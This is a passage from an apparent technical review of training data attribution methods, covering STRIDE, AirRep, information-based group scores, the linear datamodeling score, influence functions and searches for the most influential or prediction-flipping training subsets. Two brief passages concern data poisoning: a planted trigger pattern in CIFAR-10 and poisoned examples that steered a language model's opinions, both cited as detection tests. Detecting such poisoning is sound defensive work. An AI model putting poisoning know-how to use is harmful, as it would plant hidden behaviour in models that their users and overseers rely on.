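STRIDE scored between 0.158 and 0.179, compared with 0.113 to 0.127 for LoGRA, a method based on compressed gradients. On the largest model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours on one GPU. Dagli and colleagues estimated from partial runs that LoGRA would take 52.3 hours.

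STRIDE is the best of the methods tested, but its predictions are weak. On the largest model it scored 0.167, while a general text-similarity model that doesn't use the trained network scored 0.128 in three hours. Without the training term that encourages additivity, STRIDE's score fell to 0.092. The operators' responses evidently aren't additive unless they are trained to be, and additivity raises the LDS because the LDS sums the scores.

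Another test compared one training step on the top-ranked examples with one on random examples. The differences in log-probability per token were tiny and mixed, from −0.0125 to +0.0055. The paper treats negative values as a success, but under its own formula they mean the top-ranked examples helped less than random ones.

### Learning a representation of the whole group

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, allow a group's score to differ from the sum of its members' scores. Their method, AirRep, trains an encoder that turns each text into a vector. The score of a group S for a target text x is

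Enc(x) · Agg(Enc(z) for every z in S),

where Enc is the encoder and Agg combines the members' vectors into one. If Agg simply added the vectors, the score would be additive. AirRep uses attention instead, which can weight each member differently depending on the rest of the group. A second near-duplicate can then add less than the first, or more. The formula makes room for interactions, but the encoder has to learn the right ones from its training data.

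AirRep trains an encoder on groups of examples and their measured effects on a model. To run AirRep for comparison, Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each of 500 subsets of 500 examples. The encoder started from a small text-similarity model. Once trained, it can score new texts without computing gradients of the language model.

On the three smaller language models, AirRep's LDS was 0.141 to 0.159, a little below STRIDE's. Dagli and colleagues didn't complete a run on the largest model and extrapolated that it would take 116 hours. Results on a fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters were mixed:

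| Fine-tuning dataset | Subsets used in the test | AirRep | STRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 100 | 0.226 | 0.243 |
| Tulu | 100 | 0.151 | 0.161 |
| FLAN | 100 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| SafeRLHF | 5 | 0.461 | 0.400 |

The SafeRLHF figures are the highest but the least reliable, because each is based on ranking only five subsets. These tests provide little evidence about interactions, since a random subset rarely leaves out a whole cluster of near-duplicates while keeping everything else.

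AirRep and STRIDE had no real advantage over word matching for choosing fine-tuning data. Models trained on 1,000 examples selected by any of the three methods scored between 49 and 50 on a measure of overlap with the reference answers, compared with 43 for random selection.

AirRep's scores can also reflect resemblance rather than influence. Dagli and colleagues planted 100 copies of each of a few dozen mathematics problems in a model's training data. AirRep's published encoder, which they did not retrain for this model, found the planted copy for 89.8% of the problems the model had memorised and 94.2% of those it had not. An encoder that measured the effect of training should have done better on the memorised problems.

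### Scoring a group by the uncertainty it removes

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* scores groups jointly and needs only one trained model. Its main measure, information loss, is the increase in uncertainty about a prediction when a group is missing. A trained network gives one definite output, so the method adds uncertainty by treating the network as a linear model of its gradients with noisy data. The information loss is then

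½ log(variance without the group / variance with all the data).

In the five-point regression, the variance of the slope is inversely proportional to the curvature if the data outweigh the model's prior assumptions. Removing A and B cuts the curvature from 11 to 3, so the information loss is ½ log(11/3) = 0.65. (The unit is the nat, which uses natural logarithms.)

| Pair removed | True change in slope | Information loss |
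|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1.33 | 0.65 |
| A and C | −0.83 | 0.30 |
| D and E | +0.78 | 0.10 |
| C and D | +0.06 | 0.10 |

Information loss puts the first three pairs in the right order, which the additive estimate reversed. It also reflects the interaction between A and B, since each scores 0.23 alone and the pair scores more than twice that. But D and E get the same score as C and D, even though removing C and D barely changes the slope. The variance depends only on the inputs, so information loss ignores the labels and can't show whether a group raises or lowers the prediction.

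Finding the group with the largest information loss would require checking every combination of examples, so the method builds the group greedily, one example at a time. There is no guarantee of how close the result is to the best group. A related measure, information gain, is the reduction in uncertainty from training on the group alone. Each further example adds less to it, so a greedy search achieves at least 63% of the highest possible information gain.

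Adding a second copy of an example to a group increases information gain only slightly, so the search favors varied examples. Information loss, by contrast, grows when every copy is removed. The paper proves that the two measures agree when the assumed noise is very large, but in that limit both reduce to a sum of squared similarities between the test example and each member of the group, so interactions between members disappear.

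Preparing the scores takes one pass over the training data, which requires about as much computation as one round of training. It also requires storing a few thousand numbers per example. A faster version of information gain turns each step of the search into a lookup in a vector database.

In one test, the researchers removed groups of 200 to 1,200 CIFAR-10 images chosen to explain a correct prediction, retrained the network and checked whether the prediction became wrong. Their methods did slightly better than TRAK, which they ran without averaging over several networks. On pictures of clothing, their methods did clearly better than the others, but on a small language task EK-FAC influence was stronger when the groups were small. All the methods could remove only training examples from the test example's own class. This restriction suits a score without a sign, because examples from the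 same class usually support the prediction.

Another test added a small pattern to 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and changed their labels, so that the pattern caused errors. For each error, the top 50 examples ranked by information loss included all of the altered images responsible, compared with 5.8% for EK-FAC influence and 0.9% for TRAK. Simple similarity between the network's internal representations found 98.5%, so a method can do well on this test without measuring joint effects.

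Experiments on choosing small training sets give better evidence for joint scoring. A network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images reached 35.3% accuracy when the images were selected by information gain, 30.8% when they were selected at random, and 15.7% when they were selected by TRAK. Much of TRAK's deficit came from an uneven mix of classes, but information gain still did better after the researchers balanced the classes.

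### Which methods can represent interactions

| Method | Training required | Score for a group | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | Up to hundreds of thousands of models | Sum of fitted weights | No |
| TRAK | A few models on random subsets | Sum of gradient-based scores | No |
| Data Shapley | Thousands of models on subsets | Sum of average gains | No |
| STRIDE | One model and 1,000 small add-ons | Sum of recovered scores | No |
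| AirRep | Hundreds of short fine-tuning runs and an encoder | One vector for the whole group | Possible, if the encoder learns them |
| Information loss | One model | Joint increase in uncertainty | Yes, but without direction |

### When to pay for training on subsets

Training on subsets makes sense when one run takes seconds or minutes and there are many predictions to explain. The compute required hardly depends on the number of predictions, and the scores reflect actual training rather than a local approximation of it. For a single prediction from a network that takes a day to train, TRAK with a few networks is more practical.

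If there are only a few candidate groups, it is better to leave out one group at a time and retrain. Measuring the effects of the 380 crowdworkers who contributed to MultiNLI this way takes 380 retrained models, or a few thousand with repeated runs, and doesn't require assuming that effects are additive. Fitting weights to individual examples would take far more training and measure the group effects less directly.

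Named groups also make interactions practical to estimate, because an analyst can leave out whole groups at random and fit one weight per group instead of one per example. For the 28 labelling rules in Koh and colleagues' dataset, an analyst could estimate the 28 weights and 378 pair terms from a few thousand quick logistic regressions. The same approach would work for a dozen hospitals or suppliers, where the pair terms would show which sources can replace each other.

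Fully retraining a large language model on hundreds of subsets is rarely possible, and substitutes that need less compute predict the results of retraining poorly. Their scores are more useful for narrowing down the candidate groups. Researchers can then use the available compute to retrain a smaller model, or repeat only the fine-tuning, without one or two suspected groups.

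## Checking an estimate against retraining

Retraining a model without a suspected group also tests the estimate that singled the group out. A single retraining run proves little, because a network's outputs vary from run to run even on the same data, and a method can be right about one group by luck. A proper test covers many groups and repeats the training:

1. Choose the target, such as the loss on one test case, and draw the groups.
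2. Fix the method's settings and record its estimate for each group.
3. Train the model on all the data several times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in training). Do the same without each group.
4. For each group, subtract the average target of the full-data models from the average target of the models trained without it.
5. Compare these measured effects with the estimates, both in rank and in size.

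The settings have to be fixed before the results are seen, because adjusting them afterward fits the method to the test. For influence estimates, the main setting is the damping. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) points out that choosing it by retraining usually takes too much computation. A less demanding precaution is to report results for several values, as Heo and colleagues did on two image datasets with damping from 0.005 to 0.1.

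### Which groups to remove

A method looks good when it is tested on random groups. When Choi and colleagues removed a random 30% of MNIST, the additive estimate still had a rank correlation of 0.992 with their reference. Explanations usually involve coherent groups, whose effects are harder to predict, so a test should include them.

Groups of very different sizes also make the test easier, because a method that only counted members could rank the groups quite well. It is better to draw random and coherent groups of the same size and report the results for each kind separately.

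To claim that a particular group matters, researchers also need a control. If the group is all the positive scans from one hospital, the control should be the same number of positive scans drawn from all the hospitals. Otherwise the effect may come from having fewer positive scans. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a simpler control that Dai and colleagues (2026) used in a study of 15 grammatical phenomena. Filters had already picked out the sentences that showed each phenomenon directly. Removing the most influential of the other sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of them at random.

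### Ranks and sizes

A rank correlation depends only on order, so it can be perfect even when every estimate is far too small. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | Measured rise in loss | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.00 | 0.90 |
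| R² | | −1.11 | 0.97 |
| Average absolute error | | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Method X ranks the groups perfectly, but its R² is negative, so predicting the average effect for every group would have been more accurate. Method Y ranks two groups in the wrong order but is far more useful to someone who needs to know how much damage removing a group would do.

Researchers have to compute R² on the raw estimates, as Choi and colleagues did, because fitting a line to them beforehand would correct the scale and hide the error. R² and rank correlation can also move in opposite directions. On the dog and fish photographs, Choi and colleagues' correction with one weight for the whole group raised R² but lowered the rank correlation from 0.984 to 0.981.

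### Training noise

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same training example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. The effect of a group is usually larger than that of a single example, but noise can still hide it.

Suppose that the loss on a test case varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that removing a group raises the average loss by 0.005 (both numbers are invented). The difference between one run with the group and one run without it has a standard error of about 0.028, more than five times the effect. With R runs on each side, the standard error is 0.02 × √(2/R), so reducing it to half the effect, 0.0025, takes 128 runs on each side.

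The full-data model also needs repeated training runs. It is the baseline for every measured effect, so an error in the baseline shifts all the effects by the same amount. This leaves their ranking unchanged but makes all their sizes wrong.

Noise can also make a good method look bad. If the noise in the measurements varies as much as the true effects do, even a perfect estimate would have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.71 with the measurements. Researchers can estimate the highest correlation any method could reach by retraining everything a second time with new seeds, correlating the two sets of measured effects, and taking the square root of that correlation.

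In its neural network tests, *Most Influential Subset Selection* averages both the influence estimates and the measured effects over five models with the same starting parameters but different seeds. Five runs are enough to measure large effects, but the example above would need many more.

Comparing averages across runs can still miss a change. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) points out that some training examples drastically alter the distribution of outputs across runs without necessarily altering the mean. For instance, the patient's risk score might be near 0.5 in every run before a group is removed, then near 0.1 in half the runs and near 0.9 in the rest. The average hasn't changed, but the score now depends on the seed.

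### The linear datamodeling score

The usual summary of such tests is the LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced in their paper on TRAK. Researchers draw M random training subsets S₁, …, S_M, each with the same fraction α of the data, and train a model on each. If v(Sⱼ) is the target after training on subset Sⱼ, and τᵢ is the method's score for example i, then

LDS = rank correlation between v(Sⱼ) and the sum of τᵢ over the examples in Sⱼ, for j = 1, …, M.

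In *Daunce* (2025), the scores should predict the model's expected output over the randomness of training. Training once on each subset therefore gives only a noisy measurement of that expected output.

The five-point regression is small enough to work out in full. There are ten subsets that keep three of the five points. The influence scores for keeping a point, in elevenths, are +2 each for A and B, +3 for C, and −3.5 each for D and E.

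| Points kept | Number of subsets | Slope after retraining | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D and E | 1 | −0.33 | −4 |
| D and E with A or B | 2 | 0.17 | −5 |
| A and B with D or E | 2 | 1.06 | 0.5 |
| C, one of A and B, one of D and E | 4 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1.78 | 7 |

The LDS is high, at 0.96. The scores get only the top two rows in the wrong order, so they again misrank the removal with the largest effect. As predictions of the change in slope, the same scores have an R² of 0.67, and the removal of A and B accounts for 72% of the squared error.

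*Most Influential Subset Selection* criticizes LDS for assuming that a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences, which is false even in linear regression. A higher LDS may therefore mean that a method is better at attribution, or only that it fits this flawed assumption.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the score is undefined even though the individual Shapley values are exactly right. There are four groups of training data, and the model succeeds only if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of ¼, so every subset of two groups has a predicted value of ½. But the model succeeds with four of these six subsets and fails with the other two. Because the six predictions are all equal, their rank correlation with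 the actual results cannot be calculated.

The same problem appeared when they trained models on combinations of eight groups. They fitted several datamodels that allow interactions, and tested both the direct predictions of each and the sums of the individual scores derived from it. For a flexible nonlinear datamodel, the direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the results of training, but the sums had a correlation of only 0.386. A linear datamodel scored 0.341 both ways. By LDS, which uses the sums, the nonlinear datamodel is barely better than the linear one, although its direct predictions are far more accurate.

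LDS doesn't require the true effects to be additive. Its outcomes come from real training, so strong interactions lower the score of any method that ignores them. Most attribution methods produce one score per example, and LDS measures how well adding up those scores works, which people do in practice. It also tests arbitrary sets. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), which applies LDS to sources in a prompt instead of training data, contrasts it with a test that removes only the highest-scoring sources. A method can do well on that test even if its scores for the other sources are wrong.

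This defence holds when every method being compared scores examples individually. When a method predicts a group's effect jointly, researchers should correlate its direct predictions with the outcomes. Heo and colleagues did this, and therefore avoided the name LDS.

In both cases, if each subset contains half the data, only about one subset in a thousand leaves out a whole group of ten near-duplicates, so the score also provides almost no information about the effect of removing them all.

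### Tests that need fewer retrained models

*Bergson* (2026) describes an open-source attribution library whose LDS check takes hundreds of training runs. For models too large to retrain that often, the library includes a set of invented facts and measures whether attribution retrieves the documents that imply each answer. This tests whether a method finds relevant texts, but not whether it estimates the size of an effect accurately.

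Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether influence identified the text they had removed. Their experiment needs only one retrained model, but it only works for properties that individual examples carry on their own, which excludes properties that arise from interactions among examples.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without single examples | Whether individual scores are right | Interactions |
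| Retraining without chosen groups | Rank and size for the groups that matter | Groups that nobody chose |
| LDS | Whether summed scores rank random subsets | Sizes, and most coherent groups |
| Removing the top-ranked examples | Whether the method finds data that matter | Errors in the rest of the ranking |
| Finding planted or known data | Whether the method finds a known source | Size, and effects that arise jointly |

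### Is influence fragile in deep networks?

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. According to the summary in *IMU* (2025), they found that the estimates' accuracy depended on the network's architecture, depth, width, parameterisation and regularisation. The estimates often failed to predict the effects of retraining.

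Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) answered in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* that the estimates approximate something else. As Choi and colleagues describe the result, practical influence estimates for neural networks come closer to the proximal Bregman response than to leave-one-out retraining. To find this response, one starts from the trained model and minimises

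average change in outputs + ε × (sum of the group's losses) + (λ/2) × (distance from the old parameters)².

Setting ε to −1/n removes the group, as before, and λ is the damping. The first term is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the outputs on the training data have moved, on a scale that depends on the loss. When the loss is half the squared error, the divergence is half the squared change in the output. The penalties keep the outputs and parameters near their old values, whereas retraining starts again from random parameters.

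The proximal Bregman response makes sense even for a network that never reached its lowest loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that neither penalty can be negative and both are zero at the trained parameters, so when ε is zero, the trained model is the exact minimum wherever training stopped. *Steering by Influence* (2026) calls damped influence the exact influence for this different object. It is exact only for a tiny change in the group's weight. Removing the group completely still requires extrapolation, with the same errors that interactions cause elsewhere.

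The five-point regression shows how an estimate can agree with the proximal Bregman response but disagree with retraining. Under that response, removing A and B changes the slope by −4/(3 + 5λ), and removing A and C changes it by −5/(6 + 5λ). The damped influence estimates for the same removals are −4/(11 + 5λ) and −5/(11 + 5λ).

| Change in the slope | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −1.333 | −0.833 |
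| Proximal Bregman response, λ = 1 | −0.500 | −0.455 |
| Damped influence, λ = 1 | −0.250 | −0.313 |
| Proximal Bregman response, λ = 10 | −0.075 | −0.089 |
| Damped influence, λ = 10 | −0.066 | −0.082 |

In this model, the proximal Bregman response equals retraining when there is no damping. Heavy damping brings the influence estimate close to the response, but both then rank the two pairs in the reverse of the order from retraining. The estimate and the response are close because damping penalises any large movement, so the lost curvature hardly matters. Good agreement with the response can therefore come partly from a strong penalty, and a report that uses the response as a reference should state the damping.

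Bae and colleagues explain what influence computes, but they concede Basu, Pope and Feizi's practical point. The question of what would have happened if a hospital had never supplied its data is about retraining. The quantity that influence computes is more relevant to a question about one particular trained network, since retraining produces a different network.

Later work attributes the mismatch with retraining to several causes. Part of it comes from the calculation, since agreement improved in 2025 when Wang and colleagues computed the inverse curvature more accurately. Part comes from the reference, because a single training run is too noisy for an estimate to match. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore study how the distribution of outputs across training runs depends on the data. They derive influence functions as a limit of unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of a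 data change through the steps of training, and they don't require the loss to curve upwards everywhere. This connects influence to retraining again, but across many runs rather than in one.

Panda and colleagues treat influence as a statistical test that accounts for the randomness of training, and their algorithm needs only one training run. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, it reliably detected poisoned examples that steered the model's opinions. Detecting such examples is easier than measuring how much they affect the model, so this result supports using the method for detection more than for measurement.

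### Two studies that seem to disagree

In 2026, two studies with three authors in common measured different things about the additive estimate and appeared to reach opposite conclusions. Choi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.98 on three models, two of them neural networks. Heo and colleagues found a strong correlation on MNIST but almost none in their hardest settings.

| | Choi and colleagues | Heo and colleagues |
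|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 random groups, mainly 1% to 30% of the data | 50 groups of similar examples, usually 400 each |
| Target | Loss on each of 100 test examples, scored separately | Average loss on test data |
| Reference | Proximal Bregman response | Retraining from scratch |
| Damping | The same in estimate and reference | In the estimate only |
| Randomness in the reference | Almost none, since it starts from the trained model | New training run for each group |

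Group size doesn't explain the difference. Heo and colleagues removed 400 of MNIST's 60,000 images, a smaller share than in any of Choi and colleagues' main tests, and the effects of smaller removals should be easier to predict.

Noise in the retraining runs probably explains some of the additive estimate's failure, because Heo and colleagues apparently trained only once without each group. But noise can't explain all of it, since their interaction-aware estimate correlated with the same measurements even where the additive estimate failed. No estimate could do that consistently if the measurements were mostly noise.

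A straight-line estimate also suits the loss on a single test example better than the average loss, because the single-example loss usually has a larger gradient.

The effects of group type and reference are harder to separate, because each study changed both at once. For Koh and colleagues' logistic regressions, the estimates ranked coherent groups well against retraining, although group sizes varied widely. Similarity among a group's members therefore doesn't ruin the ranking by itself in a simple model. On the two-layer network that Basu, You and Feizi tested in 2020, the additive estimate had no significant correlation with retraining, which suggests that the reference accounts for much of the gap in neural networks. Settling the question would require testing the same trained networks on both random and similar groups, and comparing each estimate with both references.

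Until then, Choi and colleagues' result supports using the additive estimate for random groups to predict how a given network would respond to a small adjustment. Heo and colleagues' design is much closer to testing what would happen if a network were trained without one hospital's patients.

### What to look for in a reported group explanation

Suppose a report says that scans from one hospital raised a patient's pneumonia score by 0.3. A reader should look for the following:

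- **The reference.** The report should say whether 0.3 comes from retraining, from the proximal Bregman response or only from an estimate.
- **The group's own result.** A good average over other groups is no substitute for retraining without this hospital's scans.
- **A control group.** Removing equally many scans with the same mix of labels from all the hospitals should have a clearly smaller effect.
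- **The number of runs.** The effect should come with its spread over seeds, for the full data as well as for the reduced data.
- **The test groups.** If the report cites a method's accuracy, it should include coherent groups of about this size.
- **Errors in size.** A rank correlation or an LDS alone can't support a figure such as 0.3.
- **The order of events.** If the researchers searched for the group with the largest estimated effect, they should have measured its effect afterwards in fresh training runs.

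Few reports will meet every condition, especially for large models. If nobody has retrained the model without the group, the report should include only the claim that the method points to this hospital and leave out the 0.3 figure.

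## Finding the group that matters most

An analyst who already suspects a group of training examples can test it by retraining. Otherwise, the analyst has to search the training data, usually for the most influential set, which is the set of k training points whose removal changes the target function most. The analyst chooses k and the direction of the change.

Trying every set takes far too long. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 points from 100, and Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that checking them all would take roughly 200 days at one microsecond per set. Checking every set of 11 would take about 4.5 years. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of leaving 16 people out of a study of 16,500. If each analysis took one second, checking every choice would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

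### Two searches that miss the best pair

The running example is small enough to check all ten possible pairs of training examples. The model is a line through the origin with a slope of 1, and the target is its prediction at x = 1. Removing A and B lowers this prediction the most, from 1 to −1/3.

One-pass search scores every point on the full data and takes the k points with the highest scores. C has the highest influence and A and B tie for second, so the search returns C and one of those two, say A. Removing that pair lowers the prediction only to 1/6. Scoring each point by the exact effect of removing it alone gives the same pair, because C still scores slightly higher than A and B.

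Adaptive greedy search removes the top-scoring point, refits the model and rescores the remaining points before choosing the next one. Here it removes C first, which lowers the slope to 0.7. Removing either A or B would now lower the slope by another 0.53, while removing D or E would raise it. The search therefore removes A and also ends with a slope of 1/6.

If the search continues, it also removes B, and A, B and C are the best set of three. But the best single point is C and the best pair is A and B, so a search that only adds points to its set can't find both, however accurate its scores are.

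### An exact search for one slope

Konrad and Kuschnig turn their formula for a model with one slope into an exact search. Write w for a point's pull (x times its distance above the line), c for the curvature it supplies (x²) and T for the total curvature. Removing a set S then lowers the slope by

(sum of w over S) / (T − sum of c over S).

In the running example, w is 2 for A and B, 3 for C, and −3.5 for D and E. The value of c is 4 for A and B and 1 for the others, so T is 11.

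Sorting the points can't maximise this ratio directly, but it can show whether any set of k points lowers the slope by more than some amount η. As long as the denominator is positive, the ratio is larger than η exactly when

sum of (w + ηc) over S > ηT.

The left side is a sum of one score per point, so the k points with the highest scores maximize it. If they pass the test, their ratio becomes the new η and the search repeats. If not, no other set can pass, so the current η is the largest possible effect.

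| η | Score of A and B | Score of C | Score of D and E | Top pair | Fall in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | −3.50 | A and C | 5/6 |
| 5/6 | 5.33 | 3.83 | −2.67 | A and B | 4/3 |
| 4/3 | 7.33 | 4.33 | −2.17 | A and B | 4/3 |

When η is 0, the score is w, so the first round is the same as one-pass search. A larger η makes curvature count more in the score, which ranks A and B above C. The third round returns the same pair, and the search stops.

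Konrad and Kuschnig compared the method with full enumeration on simulated datasets of up to 50 points, looking for sets of up to three points. The method found the best set every time in more than 10,000 runs per design, while greedy search sometimes missed it. It chose 100,000 points from a million in less than 0.2 seconds, and no run in the main timing tests needed more than six rounds.

The method requires the effect to be one sum divided by another, so that each point can have its own w and c. With several coefficients, the remaining curvature is a matrix, and the effect of removing a point depends on how its inputs overlap with those of the other removed points. In logistic regression and neural networks, the curvature also changes as the parameters move.

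Konrad and Kuschnig can include other variables by first using them to predict x and y, then subtracting those predictions. They keep the adjusted values fixed while they search. A full refit would also change the adjustment, so the most influential set could be different.

They applied the method to seven randomised trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). In two of the trials, removing a single observation reverses the sign of the estimated average effect, and removing 15 is enough in all seven. In most cases, greedy search found sets with nearly the largest possible effect, though often not the sets with the largest effect. In a trial from Mongolia, however, it selected an early observation that wasn't in the best larger sets, and the gap between its sets' effect and the largest possible effect widened as the sets grew.

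### When adaptive search helps

*Most Influential Subset Selection* proves that one-pass search can fail in ordinary linear regression. The proofs use data that fit a linear model perfectly except at two points, and they give three results:

- Ranking by influence can miss even the single most influential point if the two points have different leverage.
- Ranking by exact single effects can fail because of amplification, if there are several copies of each of the two points and one has more leverage than the other.
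- Ranking by exact single effects can also fail because of cancellation, if the two points have any cross-leverage.

Each proof shows that the search fails for some choice of labels and test input. It still fails when the test input changes slightly, so these failures aren't isolated, but the proofs don't show how common they are in real data.

Adaptive search can handle cancellation, as the earlier example with P, Q and an intercept shows. Removing the third point in that example, R, lowers the prediction by 0.75, more than removing P (0.5) or Q (0.25).

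One-pass search therefore chooses R and P. Removing both lowers the prediction by 0.75, the same as removing R alone. Adaptive search removes R and refits the line. Removing P would now have no effect on the prediction, while removing Q would lower it by another 3.25, so the search chooses Q. R and Q are the best pair, and removing both lowers the prediction by 4.

The paper proves that, in its cancellation setup, adaptive search finds the best set of up to two points if that set includes the most influential single point. The proof doesn't cover larger sets. When the best set doesn't include that point, adaptive search makes a mistake in its first step and can't undo it, as happens in the paper's amplification setup and with C in the running example.

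Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible information gain because each addition helps less as the set grows. When removing training examples, though, each removal can have a larger effect as more are removed. In the running example, removing B lowers the slope by 0.29 if A is still present and by 1.05 if A has already been removed. According to the paper, even finding an approximately best set is therefore probably hard in general.

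Another approach is to search with an estimate that includes interactions between training examples. Basu and colleagues combine their second-order estimate with an optimisation method to select influential groups.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* also compares one-pass and adaptive search on real data, with 50 test points for each dataset:

| Dataset | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1,030 samples of concrete with 8 features | Linear regression |
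| Waveform | 3,254 examples from two classes, with 21 features | Logistic regression |
| MNIST | 5,000 training images of digits | Network with one hidden layer |

The one-pass search used exact single effects for linear regression and influence for the other two models. The researchers removed the chosen sets, retrained the models and measured the change in the output for each test point. Adaptive search had a larger average effect than one-pass search on all three datasets and at every set size, and it also did better on more of the test points.

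The researchers sped up the neural network experiment by removing five images at a time and continuing training from the previous parameters instead of starting again. It still took about 28 hours for sets of up to 50 images, compared with two minutes for logistic regression. Adaptive search still did better when they repeated the experiment with other random seeds, although by varying amounts. Nobody knows the best sets for these datasets, so the results show that adaptive search is better than one-pass search but not how close it comes to the optimum.

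### Reversing the conclusion of a study

Huang and colleagues asked whether removing a set of at most 1% of the data can reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. A method fails if such a set exists but removing the set it suggests leaves the sign unchanged. They tested several methods on three artificial datasets, each with 1,000 ordinary points and a few unusual ones.

| Unusual points | Slope with all data | Slope without them | One-pass, influence | One-pass, exact single effects | Greedy, exact single effects |
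|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme outlier | About 1 | About −1 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Ten points far from the rest | 0.52 | −0.99 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Ten points, with almost no spread in x among the rest | 7.40 | −1.04 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

Influence can badly underestimate the importance of an outlier. The outlier here lies so far from the other points that the fitted line passes almost exactly through it. Influence is the product of a leverage-like term and the distance from the line, and both are close to zero for an outlier this extreme. The most important point in the dataset therefore has an influence near zero, and the method selects an ordinary point for removal instead.

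Computing the exact effect of removing each point on its own solves the problem for one outlier but not for a cluster. If one of the ten points is removed, the other nine keep the line almost where it was. Huang and colleagues prove an extreme version for two outliers. As the points move away together, the sum of their individual effects approaches zero, but the effect of removing both generally does not.

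Huang and colleagues found that greedy search with exact single effects was the only method that never failed in their artificial and real datasets. They found failures of this method only in data deliberately constructed to cause them. This result seems to conflict with the Mongolian trial because the standards for success are different. Huang and colleagues count any small set that reverses the sign as a success, even if it has three points where two would do. By that standard, greedy search also succeeds in the running example if it may remove three points.

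That standard makes sense for checking whether a study's conclusion is fragile. An explanation needs a stricter standard because it identifies particular points as responsible. In the running example, greedy search with two removals would select C, which isn't in the best pair.

### How few points would flip a prediction?

For a classifier, the natural question is how few training points would have to be removed to change a prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) suggest in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* that the answer could help people challenge automatic decisions. For example, a student given a poor grade by an automatic system might argue that the few training essays responsible for the grade were irrelevant or wrongly marked.

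The basic method estimates how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability. It sorts the estimates and adds them up until the total is large enough to move the prediction across the decision threshold. A refined version then updates the parameters as if those examples had been removed, recalculates the estimates, and looks for a smaller set within the first one. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average.

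The researchers tested the method on logistic regressions that classify text. These are the results of the refined version for models that use word counts:

| Task | Training examples | Test cases with a set found | Test cases flipped after retraining | Average size of the sets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 78% | 78% | 151 |
| Essays | 11,678 | 12% | 11% | 134 |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 91% | 91% | 345 |
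| Hate speech | 9,632 | 67% | 60% | 415 |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 99% | 91% | 177 |

The refinement made the sets much smaller, with the average size for movie reviews falling from 247 to 151. But the smaller sets were sometimes less reliable, especially when the model used features from the language model BERT instead of word counts. With BERT features on tweets, the refined method found a set for 90% of test cases, but retraining flipped the prediction for only 68%.

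### Changing labels instead of removing points

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, look for the fewest training labels that would have to change to flip a prediction. Relabelling usually takes fewer examples than removal, because it removes an example's original influence and adds influence in the opposite direction. On average, relabelling took 67 examples for a dataset of loans, 139 for movie reviews and 49 for hate speech, while the refined removal method needed 440, 637 and 412.

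The running example shows the same difference. Changing A's label from 3 to −3 lowers the slope from 1 to −1/11, so relabelling one point makes the prediction negative, while removal takes two points. The effect of relabelling is also easier to estimate. In least squares, the curvature depends only on the inputs, so new labels don't change it, and adding up the estimated effects of several new labels gives their exact combined effect. In logistic regression, the sum is only approximate.

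The paper's abstract states that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points "can always flip a prediction", but in the paper's experiments, only 39% to 87% of predictions flipped after relabelling and retraining, depending on the dataset and features.

An experiment with planted bias gave a more useful result. The researchers gave each loan applicant an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and changed the labels of 90% of the creditworthy applicants with tag X to "default". For each of the trained model's errors, they then looked for a set of training examples whose labels would have to change to correct it. For misclassified applicants with tag X, an average of 60% of the examples in each set came from the altered group, compared with 23% for applicants with tag Y. The sets therefore pointed towards the cause, although many of the examples in them were unrelated to it.

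### What a flipping set proves

Anyone with the data and the training procedure can check a flipping set by retraining the model without it. For logistic regression, one run is enough. If the prediction flips, it depended on those points, even if the search that found them was crude. A neural network requires repeated runs.

A prediction is fragile if removing a small set of training examples would flip it. The predicted probability also partly indicates fragility, since predictions near the threshold are easier to flip. But Yang, Jain and Wallace found that removing a small set would also flip some predictions the model made with high confidence.

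A flipping set doesn't show that its members are faulty. In one example, the model classified a positive film review as negative, and removing a single negative review from the training data corrected the error. Both reviews mention sex and drugs but otherwise have little in common, which is a reasonable argument against the prediction. A person still has to compare the reviews to make that argument, because removing a correctly labelled and relevant example can also flip a close prediction.

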